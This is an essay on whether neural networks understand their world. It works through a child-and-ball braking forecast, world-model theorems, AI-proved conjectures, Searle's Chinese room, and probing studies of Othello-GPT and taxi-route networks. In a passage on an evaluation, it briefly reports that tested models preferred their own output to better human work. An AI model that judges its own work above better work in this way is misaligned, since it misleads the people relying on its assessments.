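Suppose a network uses observations of a street to predict whether drivers will brake. Normally, the chance that a child will run out in the next few seconds is 0.1 percent (all numbers here are invented). Drivers brake 95 percent of the time when a child runs out and 10 percent of the time otherwise. The predicted chance of braking is therefore 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.10 × 0.999, or about 10 percent.

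Then a ball rolls into the road. If a ball is about 430 times as likely to appear just before a child runs out as at other times, the chance of a child rises from 0.001 to 0.3. The ideal forecast of braking rises from about 0.10 to 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.10 × 0.7 = 0.355. It rises because a child has become more likely, even though nobody has seen one.

Training rewards a network for making this adjustment. Under the logarithmic penalty used to train language models, a network that ignored the ball and kept predicting 10 percent would have an average penalty of about 0.88 in scenes with a ball. Predicting 35.5 percent would lower that average to about 0.65.

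But a network could reach 0.65 without representing a child, by learning only that a ball raises the chance of braking to 35.5 percent. The formula specifies the ideal predictor's output but not how the predictor computes it.

Defenders can reply that such shortcuts become unmanageable as the situations vary. The ball may come from a schoolyard or from behind a high fence, or an adult may already be bending down to pick it up. With 20 such details, each either present or absent, there are 1,048,576 combinations, and most of them will never appear in the recordings. A network that memorized a separate braking figure for each combination it saw would have no figure for a new one. Estimating the chance of a child from the details, and then the chance of braking from the chance of a child, is far simpler. That simplicity makes it plausible that training on varied data produces something like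 a model of the situation, but does not prove it. Researchers have to look inside a network to find out which solution it learned.

Training gives a network less incentive to model rare events. If one recorded scene in 100,000 contains a ball, a network that ignores every ball raises its average penalty by only about 0.000002. Developers can correct for this by showing the network more of the rare scenes, if they know which ones to look for. The formula's probabilities also come from the data, so a network that learned about balls near schools may overestimate the chance of a child on a road beside a golf course. Elsewhere it may make the more dangerous mistake of underestimating that chance.

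Even a perfect forecast of what drivers do would not determine what a car *should* do. After the ball appears, there is still a 64.5 percent chance that a driver will not brake, so a system that copied the most likely action would carry on. A system can instead weight the outcomes by harm, as with the rock and the paper bag. Suppose that hitting a child counts as 1,000 units and an unnecessary stop as 5, and that a car that carries on will hit any child who runs out. Without the ball, the expected harm of carrying on is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 unit, less than the 5 units for stopping. With the ball, it is 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 units, so the car should brake every time.

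The 0.3 in the sum is the number that matters for safety. A network trained to forecast braking may have estimated it while calculating the 35.5 percent, but the car benefits only if its path planner uses that estimate. Training the planner to imitate human drivers does not guarantee that it will. Reinforcement learning can encourage it to do so if the simulator includes children who follow balls.

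### What a capable agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent cannot be good at pursuing many goals without having learned how its environment works. This theorem gives the defenders a different kind of support, because it concerns action and makes no assumption about how the system was trained.

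The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees which state it is in and chooses an action, and each possible next state has a fixed probability, P, given that state and action. The agent's goals are sequences of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. Two numbers describe how capable the agent is. The depth n is the largest number of steps in the goals it can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80 percent of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 72 percent of the time.

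By a world model, Richens and colleagues mean an estimate of P for every state, action and next state. They showed how to recover one from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method uses a series of bets. Suppose a door opens on 70 percent of a robot's pushes, but an observer doesn't know this. The observer has the robot bet on whether at most k or more than k of its next ten pushes will open the door, and the robot's first move commits it to one side. With k = 6, the chance of "at most" is about 35 percent, so a good robot bets on "more". With k = 7, it is about 62 percent, so the robot switches. The observer can tell from this switch that the door opens on roughly two-thirds of pushes. A robot that had learned nothing about the door could not place these bets well.

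With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the formula guarantees an estimate within about 7 percentage points of the door's true 70 percent. Longer goals reduce the error. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the estimates were still accurate on average. They improved as the agents mastered longer goals.

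The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. For an event with probability 0.001, like the child on an ordinary street, the same values of n and δ allow an error of about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. An agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the theorem's standard of competence. Richens and colleagues point out that agents need not learn such unlikely transitions. In traffic, these include many of the fatal ones.

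Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action need not have learned a world model. This limits what the theorem implies for Cummings's claim, because it does not apply to a network that only predicts the next word or copies a driver's next steering movement. Such a network is not pursuing goals with many steps. The theorem applies better to language models trained to finish long tasks. Even for those models, it shows that the agent's behavior contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues say they draw no deeper conclusion about what the agent knows.

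The theorem also assumes that the agent sees everything, which is not true on a street. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe, as long as δ is below one half. Cifuentes explains that the result is odd because the goals concern the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. After its first choice, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random until the required events happen, because nothing penalizes it for taking a long time. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent that saw nothing useful would not need to know the world. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. A car has to act quickly and on what it observes, so neither the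 original theorem nor the extension guarantees that a good driving system has learned where children may be hidden, such as behind a van.

### Mathematics, software and professional work

These arguments show what systems would have to know to succeed, but not how successful they are. The evidence of their success became much stronger in 2026. Open problems in mathematics are a good test of whether a language model merely repeats its training text, since nobody has written down the answers.

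On October 26, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three results by its models. The first was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how waves focus. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. The second result showed that the exponential time hypothesis, which hundreds of computer science papers had relied on, is false. The third concerned the mathematical existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks. According to a Chinese-language report by 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, the key to the wave proof was a newly constructed differential equation. OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and, the next day, a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

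A single success can mislead because failures go unreported, so an earlier release, on October 6, gives a better idea of the success rate. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. The model completely solved 63 percent of the 372, or about 6 percent of all the problems it was given, and solved special cases of another 27 percent. Of the 372 results, 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, which a machine might find by searching through many cases.

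A good deal of human mathematics applies known tools where no expert had thought to apply them. If a skeptic counts that as interpolation between known methods, then calling this result interpolation doesn't identify much of a limitation. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said that an earlier result used familiar tools in an area where they were new, and that the model "just executed like an amazing mathematician". In the same article, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggested that people had made little progress on the conjecture involved partly because they believed it, whereas the model found that it was false.

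Language models can also write machine-checkable proofs that a program has a particular property, which is similar evidence from software. Such a proof can cover every input of a given kind, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries.

This is strong evidence against the view that a network that began by predicting words can never reason. It is weaker evidence about whether such a network understands context. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a given statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement captures the original problem, as Leech and colleagues observe. Similarly, someone has to choose which property of a piece of software to prove, and the proof doesn't protect against a condition that everyone forgot.

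Professional work leaves more of its conditions unstated. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on its staff's own tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results as it would grade an employee's. The tasks require a model to gather context for itself, which benchmarks seldom do. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models scored 65 percent on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye also give three reasons why benchmark scores overstate AI's abilities: the tests often measure progress over older models instead of comparing models with people, they favor tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for them.

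By November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the top score to 82 percent. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the group's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Their trouble picking out key findings is a mild form of the relevance problem that Dreyfus described, and models that can settle famous conjectures still have it.

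This was hard to predict from the benchmark scores. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but scored 17 points lower on the real tasks. A year earlier, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, Sutskever was already puzzled that language models did so well on benchmarks and so badly in practice, and he called their ability to generalize "inadequate". Some later results from 2026 are hard to reconcile with so harsh a judgment, and the gap he described has narrowed, though it has not closed.

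In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Mollick (2026) called Fable 5.2 "almost" a general intelligence. He defined general intelligence as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, deliberately leaving out the physical world. He found that Fable 5.2's remaining weaknesses were no longer simple errors and had become harder to describe.

### From proofs to streets

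Cognitive scientists distinguish *performance*, what someone does on a task, from *competence*, the underlying ability. Millière and Buckner stress that a model can perform well without the underlying ability and perform badly despite having it. It may succeed because the answers were in its training text or because a superficial cue revealed them. It may also fail for an unrelated reason, as when a student who knows the material runs out of time.

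Memorization and superficial cues are weak explanations for the mathematical results, because the answers were not in the training text and a proof checker accepts only valid proofs. The results are therefore unusually strong evidence of competence, but only at proving stated propositions.

Ability in one field does not carry over evenly to a neighboring one. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scored a record 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. These differences are small, and programs can check the work in both fields. Driving is much further from mathematics than software engineering is.

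A mathematical problem comes with its premises, but a driver has to notice which facts matter and allow for some that nobody can see. OpenAI's model could also work for hours on each result, and its failures on most of the 4,000 problems hurt nobody. A self-driving car has a fraction of a second to respond, and it can't skip difficult scenes. In 2023, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a Tesla looked as if it could do everything but still had a long way to go in reliability. He thought language models might be in the same position.

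GPT-6 Astra does not drive cars, but a language model's general knowledge could transfer directly to driving if a company builds the model into its driving system, as Waymo does with the slower network it trained using Gemini. That knowledge should help most when the car has some time and the hard part is interpreting the scene, as with a burning vehicle beside an open lane. It helps less when a ball rolls into the road, because the car must estimate from a few camera frames how likely a child is to follow, and start braking before any child appears.

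## The view that understanding comes in kinds and degrees

A 2022 survey asked 480 researchers in language processing whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of those who replied, 51 percent said yes and 49 percent no. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, cited this split and argued that researchers need to distinguish several modes of understanding before they can say which ones a machine has.

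According to Mitchell and Krakauer, human understanding works by compression. For example, Ptolemy described the planets' paths with circles upon circles, Kepler replaced these with ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses by gravity. This kind of understanding needs little data and lets people predict what would happen if something changed. Language models instead draw on correlations across more text than anyone could read. Mitchell and Krakauer suggested that relying on such large sets of correlations might count as a new, nonhuman kind of understanding if it works well enough, as it seems to in AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

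They saw only limited signs of humanlike abstraction and reasoning in the models of 2022, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 have made that judgment out of date. But they also expected each mode to suit different problems, which is still a useful idea for driving. The statistical mode suits an ordinary commute, which resembles thousands of hours of recordings. A mattress sliding off the truck ahead is rare in recordings but easy to understand by reasoning about causes.

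Understanding can also vary in degree. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives the example of a child who says that the Earth orbits the Sun because the Sun's gravity holds it. A schoolteacher would say that the child understands, but astrophysicists at a seminar would not, because they apply a higher standard. By the same reasoning, a network might understand a junction well enough to assist an attentive driver but not to drive alone. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) similarly ties any claim of understanding to particular questions that a system has to answer and explain.

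### Concepts, facts and principles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. They divide understanding into three tiers, according to what the system connects.

*Conceptual understanding* connects the many appearances of one thing. A model has it if a single internal representation responds to the thing in any form, responds most strongly only to that thing, and changes the output when researchers alter it. Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, had a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to photographs and to descriptions in several languages. When researchers set its activation to ten times the normal maximum, the model said it was the bridge.

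*State-of-the-world understanding* means connecting concepts into facts and, in its more demanding form, updating those facts as the situation changes. The test is whether a system has an internal record that matches the situation and affects its output. An example is Othello-GPT, a small network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves and keeps an internal record of the board, which it has never seen.

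*Principled understanding* connects facts through a rule. The criterion is that a network stops relying on memorized cases and uses a procedure that also works for new ones. Researchers trained a small network on sums that wrap around at 113, as hours do at 12, so that 55 + 71 = 13. At first it only memorized its examples. Much later in training, it began to get unseen sums right because it had learned to represent numbers as angles on a circle.

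Beckmann and Queloz write about language models, but their tiers also fit driving. A self-driving car needs a concept of a school bus that works from any angle and in any light. It also needs a record that this bus has just stopped, and the principle that a large stopped vehicle, whether a school bus or an ice cream van, can hide someone about to cross.

Othello is a much easier case than a street, since it has 64 squares and the whole board is visible, and Beckmann and Queloz warn against generalizing from it. They also point out that a rule learned in training is fixed afterwards, and that finding a new rule on the spot is a separate ability. They judged language models weak at this. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 suggest that this weakness has shrunk, at least for puzzles.

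### Many mechanisms in one model

A person who can explain a rule can usually also apply it and spot mistakes in its use. Driving examiners rely on abilities going together in this way when they watch someone drive for less than an hour and then license that person for roads the examiners will never see. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that it is unsafe to infer one ability from another in language models.

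They compare a language model to a jury that works in relays. Each day a new panel reads the notes left by earlier panels, adds its own and leaves. Some jurors are experts, while others judge witnesses by their manner. Nobody presides, but the jury must deliver one verdict on the last day. The panels correspond to the network's layers, and the notes to the information that each layer passes on. Good and bad mechanisms work side by side in the model, and its output does not show which of them produced it.

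GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme. But when it was asked to complete such a poem, it ended the third line with "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". When asked, it correctly said that the two words do not rhyme. The researchers who found this called it an illusion of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann think that description goes too far, because the model could explain the scheme and detect the error. It lacked a connection between those abilities and its writing.

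On their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if its output comes from *sound circuitry*, which is internal structure that matches the part of the world the task is about closely enough to give correct results when the model uses it. The case must activate this structure, the model must apply it correctly, and the structure must control the output. Understanding has a *depth*, which is how accurate and general the structure is, and a *hold*, which is how reliably the structure governs what the model does.

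A model with shallow understanding may make the same mistakes as a model whose deep understanding doesn't reliably control its output, but they need different remedies. The first lacks the structure needed for deep understanding and needs more basic training, while post-training may be enough for the second, which has that structure but lets other mechanisms override it.

This explains a good deal about why language models are uneven, but a defender could also use it to excuse any failure by saying that the model had the understanding and another mechanism overrode it. That claim needs evidence from inside the network, which researchers have in detail mostly for small models and single tasks. Queloz and Beckmann accept that nobody can fully reverse-engineer the largest models, and they suggest tests with new cases and changed wording as a partial substitute.

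### Understanding as consistency

Another proposal from September 2026, *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), needs no access to the inside of a network. It treats a model's confidence in a statement as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the statement is true. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to "the bridge opened before 1940" and 0.4 to "the bridge did not open before 1940". A bettor can sell the model both bets for 1.10. Exactly one of them will pay out, so the bettor keeps 0.10 either way.

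A model understands a set of terms to degree (k, ε) if no bettor can guarantee a profit above ε against it by combining at most k related statements. With k = 2, the bettor can exploit inconsistent probabilities for a statement and its negation, or for two wordings of the same question. With k = 3, the bettor can also exploit failures of simple inference, such as from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". Against models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, the guaranteed profit was up to 0.15 per unit staked.

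This would measure whether a model's commitments fit together, which is part of what people mean by understanding, but a model with consistent but false beliefs would also pass. Dragonevskiy says that coherence is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient. After training against such bets, Dragonevskiy reports, the largest model was often coherent only because it was almost certain of everything, and such certainty would be a bad trait in a driver approaching a parked van.

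### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) agreed that understanding comes in degrees but thought that talk of kinds and degrees missed the point. He understood stories well in English, less well in French, still less in German, and not at all in Chinese. But some cases are clear: "My car and my adding machine, on the other hand, understand nothing." He argued that a computer likewise has no understanding at all.

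His target was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned, and storms out without paying. The story doesn't state whether he ate it, but the program could answer as a person would because it contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some supporters concluded that it understood the story.

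Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by shape. People outside pass in more symbols, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. He does not know that the symbols are stories and questions, or that his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what the computer does, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program, however good, is never enough for understanding.

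According to the *systems reply*, the man is only part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. The computer scientist John McCarthy responded in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) by calling the man Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde does not understand Chinese, but McCarthy held that Jekyll does, if the process meets certain other conditions.

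McCarthy's distinction exposes a gap in Searle's answer, because a process that a man carries out might have properties that the man lacks. But the distinction does not show that the process understands, which Searle rightly complained his critics had simply assumed. The thought experiment therefore does not settle whether the process understands.

The *robot reply*, which comes closest to describing a self-driving car, puts the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs so that its symbols are connected to real things. Searle answered that he would not know that some of the symbols came from a camera or that some of his own drove motors, and he would still only be following rules about shapes. Here too he looks for understanding only in the man, so this answer is no stronger than his answer to the systems reply. He also observed that proponents of the robot reply give up part of the original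 claim by admitting that handling symbols is not enough without a connection to the world.

Others proposed a program that simulates every nerve cell firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined a man producing the same pattern by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, and said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand. In his view, understanding depends on the brain's power to cause certain effects, and copying its pattern of activity does not reproduce those powers. He did not think that only brains like ours could have them, and wrote that whether a machine made of other materials could was an empirical question.

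### Conscious grasp and understanding in use

Critics also reminded Searle that we judge other people's understanding only by their behavior. He replied that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know they do. This suggests that "understand" has two senses.

In one sense, understanding is a conscious grasp of what something means. People who have been tickled know from experience what "tickle" refers to, and Mitchell and Krakauer mention the argument that a language model cannot know it this way. Searle wrote more about *intentionality*, the property of being about something, than about consciousness. But his evidence is what the man in the Chinese room notices about his own mind, and nobody can check a computer the same way.

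In the other sense, understanding is a capacity shown by drawing the right conclusions, coping with new cases and responding when a relevant fact changes. Good answers alone are not enough to show that a system has this capacity. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up a stored reply to every possible exchange. Millière and Buckner explain that language models do not literally work this way, because they can memorize only a limited amount, but a model could still pass a particular test by looking up stored answers.

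Researchers can test the capacity without settling the question about conscious grasp. Searle stipulated that the answers from the Chinese room are as good as a native speaker's, so his argument predicts no mistakes, and no test of the answers could refute it. If the rules the man in the room follows could drive a car equally well, the car would stop for a child whether or not anything in it understood what a child is. A tired human driver may miss a cyclist despite being conscious.

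On Searle's view, defining understanding as a useful capacity and then finding it in a machine answers a different question from the one people asked. He said that an automatic door "understands instructions" from its photoelectric cell only as a figure of speech.

Queloz and Beckmann answer with the case of a doctor who gets a surprising diagnosis from a language model and has to decide whether to trust it. A skeptic's remark that the model only matches patterns doesn't help her, because she needs to know whether the patterns follow how the disease works or just which words tend to occur together. A score of 95 percent on a medical test isn't enough either, because her patient is unusual. She also can't check how the model did on similar cases, since which cases are similar depends on the disease she is trying to identify. So she asks whether the diagnosis would change if the cause were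 different, and whether it fits the model's output about treatment. Philosophers ask the same things when they want to know whether a person understands. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that anyone who tries to do without the concept of understanding soon brings it back under another name.

This shows that the practical question is real and closely connected to the ordinary meaning of the word. It does not answer Searle, who could accept all the doctor's checks and still deny that the model grasps anything. The objection is therefore partly right, because the functional reading leaves his question aside. But that reading does not change the subject of the dispute Cummings began, since she complained about what these systems can do when information is missing. Anyone who wants to keep "understanding" for conscious minds can call the capacity something else without changing the tests.

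The doctor's problem is also harder than a regulator's in one respect. A regulator judging a whole fleet can use its average crash rate over millions of miles without knowing how the cars would handle a particular street. That average becomes less informative when the company wants to operate in a new city or in snow, and the regulator then also needs to know what the good record depended on.

### Four observable marks

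The capacity is too broad to test all at once, but four marks of it are observable.

One mark of understanding is that *the system's internal state tracks the situation*. At a four-way stop, the network should contain some record of which car arrived first. Changing that record should change which car the network predicts will go next.

Another is that *the system applies unstated conditions when, and only when, they hold*. In the car wash example, someone who only wants to ask about prices can walk. A model that always answers "drive" has learned the answer to the puzzle rather than the condition it depends on. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes an early failure of this kind. In a standard test, a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and believes the label without looking inside. GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, passed this test. But when an experimenter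 made the bag transparent, the model often failed to recognize that the person could now see the popcorn. Researchers later found that stating such implications outright removed many of these errors.

A driving system should also *respond to causes, not to things that often accompany them*. If it brakes for pedestrians at crosswalks, it should also brake for pedestrians elsewhere, and it should not brake for every empty crosswalk.

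Finally, the system should *allow for what its sensors cannot detect*. When passing a parked van that could hide a child, it should slow down or leave more room even if it detects nobody.

The positions in the dispute lead to different expectations about these marks. Searle's argument implies nothing about any of them, so the skeptics in the table are those, like Cummings, Marcus and Dreyfus, whose objections imply failures. The defenders are those who, like Sutskever, argue that good prediction requires a model of the situation.

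| Mark | Skeptics expect | Defenders expect | The kinds-and-degrees view suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal state tracks the situation | Loose associations that break down in unfamiliar cases | A record of the situation that affects the output | A record in some cases, with shortcuts competing against it |
| Unstated conditions | Success with familiar wording, failure when the condition is rarely written down or no longer applies | Success that extends to new cases as models improve | Models that can state a condition but do not always apply it |
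| Causes | Cars trained by imitation respond to whatever accompanied the driver's action | Varied data and practice with consequences teach the causes | Responses to both, in proportions that depend on the training |
| What it cannot see | Little allowance beyond what the recorded drivers made | Allowance for likely hidden causes, less for rare ones | Allowance in some places but not in others that look similar to a person |

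Almost any mixture of success and failure fits the last column, so it is the easiest to satisfy. Results support the kinds-and-degrees view only if its advocates can predict where a system will fail, or can find the competing mechanism and show that removing it corrects the error.

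## Whether the networks contain a model of what they predict

A network can reach the right answer by a shortcut, so researchers have looked inside networks for a record of the situation. Some of their most detailed work is on networks that learned a board game, a street map or the orbits of planets, because researchers know exactly what a correct record would contain in those cases.

### Probes and interventions

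As a network processes a text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and recalculates them layer by layer. The numbers are unlabeled, so researchers train a *probe*, a small separate program, to read one fact from them. To test whether a network keeps track of a game board, they save its activations from many games, along with the true position of every disc. They train the probe to predict what is on each square from the activations, then test it on new games.

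The simplest probe, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If it can recover a fact this way, the activations already contained that fact in a simple form. A more complicated probe might itself compute part of the answer, so researchers also test it on an untrained network for comparison.

Even a perfect probe shows only that the activations contain the information, and Millière and Buckner call such evidence merely correlational. A passenger's phone may show a car's exact position while the driver finds the way from memory. Anyone can learn where the car is by reading the phone, but to find out whether the driver relies on it, someone would have to change the position on the screen and see whether the driver takes a different route.

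Researchers test whether a network uses the information in its activations with an *intervention*. They change some of the activations partway through the calculation and check whether the output changes to match. For example, when researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a language model's activations, the model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects. This is strong evidence that it had been using the information.

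An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. Queloz and Beckmann point out that several combinations of mechanisms in a language model may each be enough to perform a task. If researchers disable one and the output stays the same, another may have taken over.

With enough interventions, researchers can trace a *circuit*, the part of a network that causes a particular behavior, and follow its calculation step by step. They have done this in language models for subject-verb agreement, and in 2025 Anthropic published a broader method for tracing circuits.

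### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on discs some distance away, and one move can change the color of many discs.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the small transformer Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. The network received no rules, but its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02 percent when the team removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

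A two-layer probe classified squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 percent, against 26 percent on an untrained network. The team then adjusted the network's activations until the probe classified one disc as a different color, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors per position, counting illegal moves included and legal ones left out, from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked at least as well on boards that no legal game could produce.

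Linear probes did badly on the same network, with error rates above 20 percent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The network records discs in a simple form as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. With those labels, a linear probe was right 99.6 percent of the time. The team could then change a disc's owner in the network's representation just by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

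Nanda and colleagues also found that the board record does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of a game, the network often finds the correct moves before the layer where the complete board appears. As the board fills up, a simpler rule about what surrounds an empty square may be enough. Editing the record still changed the predictions in these late positions, so the network seems to use both the record and a shortcut. This sort of mixture is to be expected if the kinds-and-degrees view is right.

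The networks also record some discs more accurately than others. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained similar networks further to output the board. The incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same next moves as the correct ones. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, traced the reason to the training signal. Recording a disc correctly lowers the penalty on the next prediction only if the disc affects which moves are legal now. The network learns about other discs only indirectly, because they may matter to later predictions or because the same weights handle other positions where they do matter, and probes read these discs less accurately.

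If this carries over to a network trained to copy drivers, the network will most reliably record whatever affects the driver's next few movements, and it might be less reliable at recording a sign about a closure several blocks ahead.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark projected a language model's internal representations onto a suitable plane and found a world map. Such a map shows that the model picked up geography from text, but only an intervention on those representations could show whether the model uses the map to answer questions.

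### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied a task closer to driving. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections, writing each route as a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. They trained one network on the shortest routes, another on "noisy" routes that would be shortest if some streets were slower or faster, and a third on routes that wandered at random. Between 96 and 99 percent of each network's routes followed real streets, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time.

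The team doubted that legal turns were good evidence of a map, and used a variant of Connect Four to show why. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in over 99 percent of positions because the columns are rarely full.

Their own tests therefore looked further ahead. Two routes that reach the same corner with the same destination should allow the same onward journeys. On a test of this, where a perfect map scores 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random routes scored 0.50. A second test measured how well the networks distinguished between the onward journeys possible from different corners. The network trained on random routes was almost perfect, while the other two missed most of the differences.

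Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the third network's routes. The map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. When they reconstructed a map from correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate, it was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the street map.

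Finally, they forced detours. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the network's turn with another legal turn picked at random, always leaving a way to reach the destination. As with a street closure, the car could not go where the network had directed it, though every street stayed on the map. When they replaced 1 percent of turns, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99 to 69 percent.

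Two years later, in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas counted how many intersections they could identify with at least 90 percent accuracy from the activations of the same three networks. The table lists their counts beside the earlier results for detours.

| Training routes | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns forced | 10% forced | 50% forced | 75% forced | Intersections identified |
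|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Noisy shortest | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% | 99.6% |

The new study reversed the earlier conclusion about the network trained on random routes. The network's activations encoded nearly every intersection and most of the streets between them. At intersections left out of the probe's training, the probe still correctly identified where a legal turn would lead 89 percent of the time.

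Beckmann and colleagues also traced how this network chooses a turn:

- The network keeps a running record of its position, which it updates from the positions at recent steps instead of working through the whole route again.
- The current position raises the probability of every turn that is legal there.
- A separate part, which the team calls a compass, holds the direction to the destination and raises the probability of turns that lead toward it.

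Interventions confirmed these steps. In one test, the team changed the recorded position to a different corner, one move from the destination. The network then chose the turn from that corner to the destination in 93 percent of trials, which it never did without the edit. When the team removed the compass instead, the network reached distant destinations 23 percent of the time, down from 94 percent, but nearly all its turns were still legal.

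According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network made the errors that produced such a strange map because it lost track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping form, so the activations for one intersection partly resemble those for others. On a long route that is still far from its destination, the signal for the true position weakens. The signal for another intersection can then dominate, and the network picks a turn that would be legal there. Such situations made up 0.1 percent of the steps in the training routes and 5.4 percent in the test, but they accounted for more than half of the illegal turns. When the team strengthened the signal for the correct position at every step, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. These errors are not random, so the earlier comparison with random errors could not rule them out.

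The original conclusion still looks right for the other two networks. The one trained on shortest routes gave the best directions, but as far as these tests show, it tracks direction and contains very little of a street map. Vafa and colleagues could read the current position from its activations 91 percent of the time. However, they averaged over the steps of their test routes, which gives busy intersections more weight, while the later study counted each intersection once and used a different method to read the activations.

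The amount of data does not fully explain the difference. The network trained on random routes had 91 million of them, while the one trained on shortest routes had 2.9 million. But the network trained on noisy routes had 31 million and was as large as the random-route network, and it handled detours no better than the shortest-route network. Variety probably mattered more. An efficient driver's routes leave out most of the ways of getting lost, so they give a network few examples of how to recover.

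### Orbits without gravity

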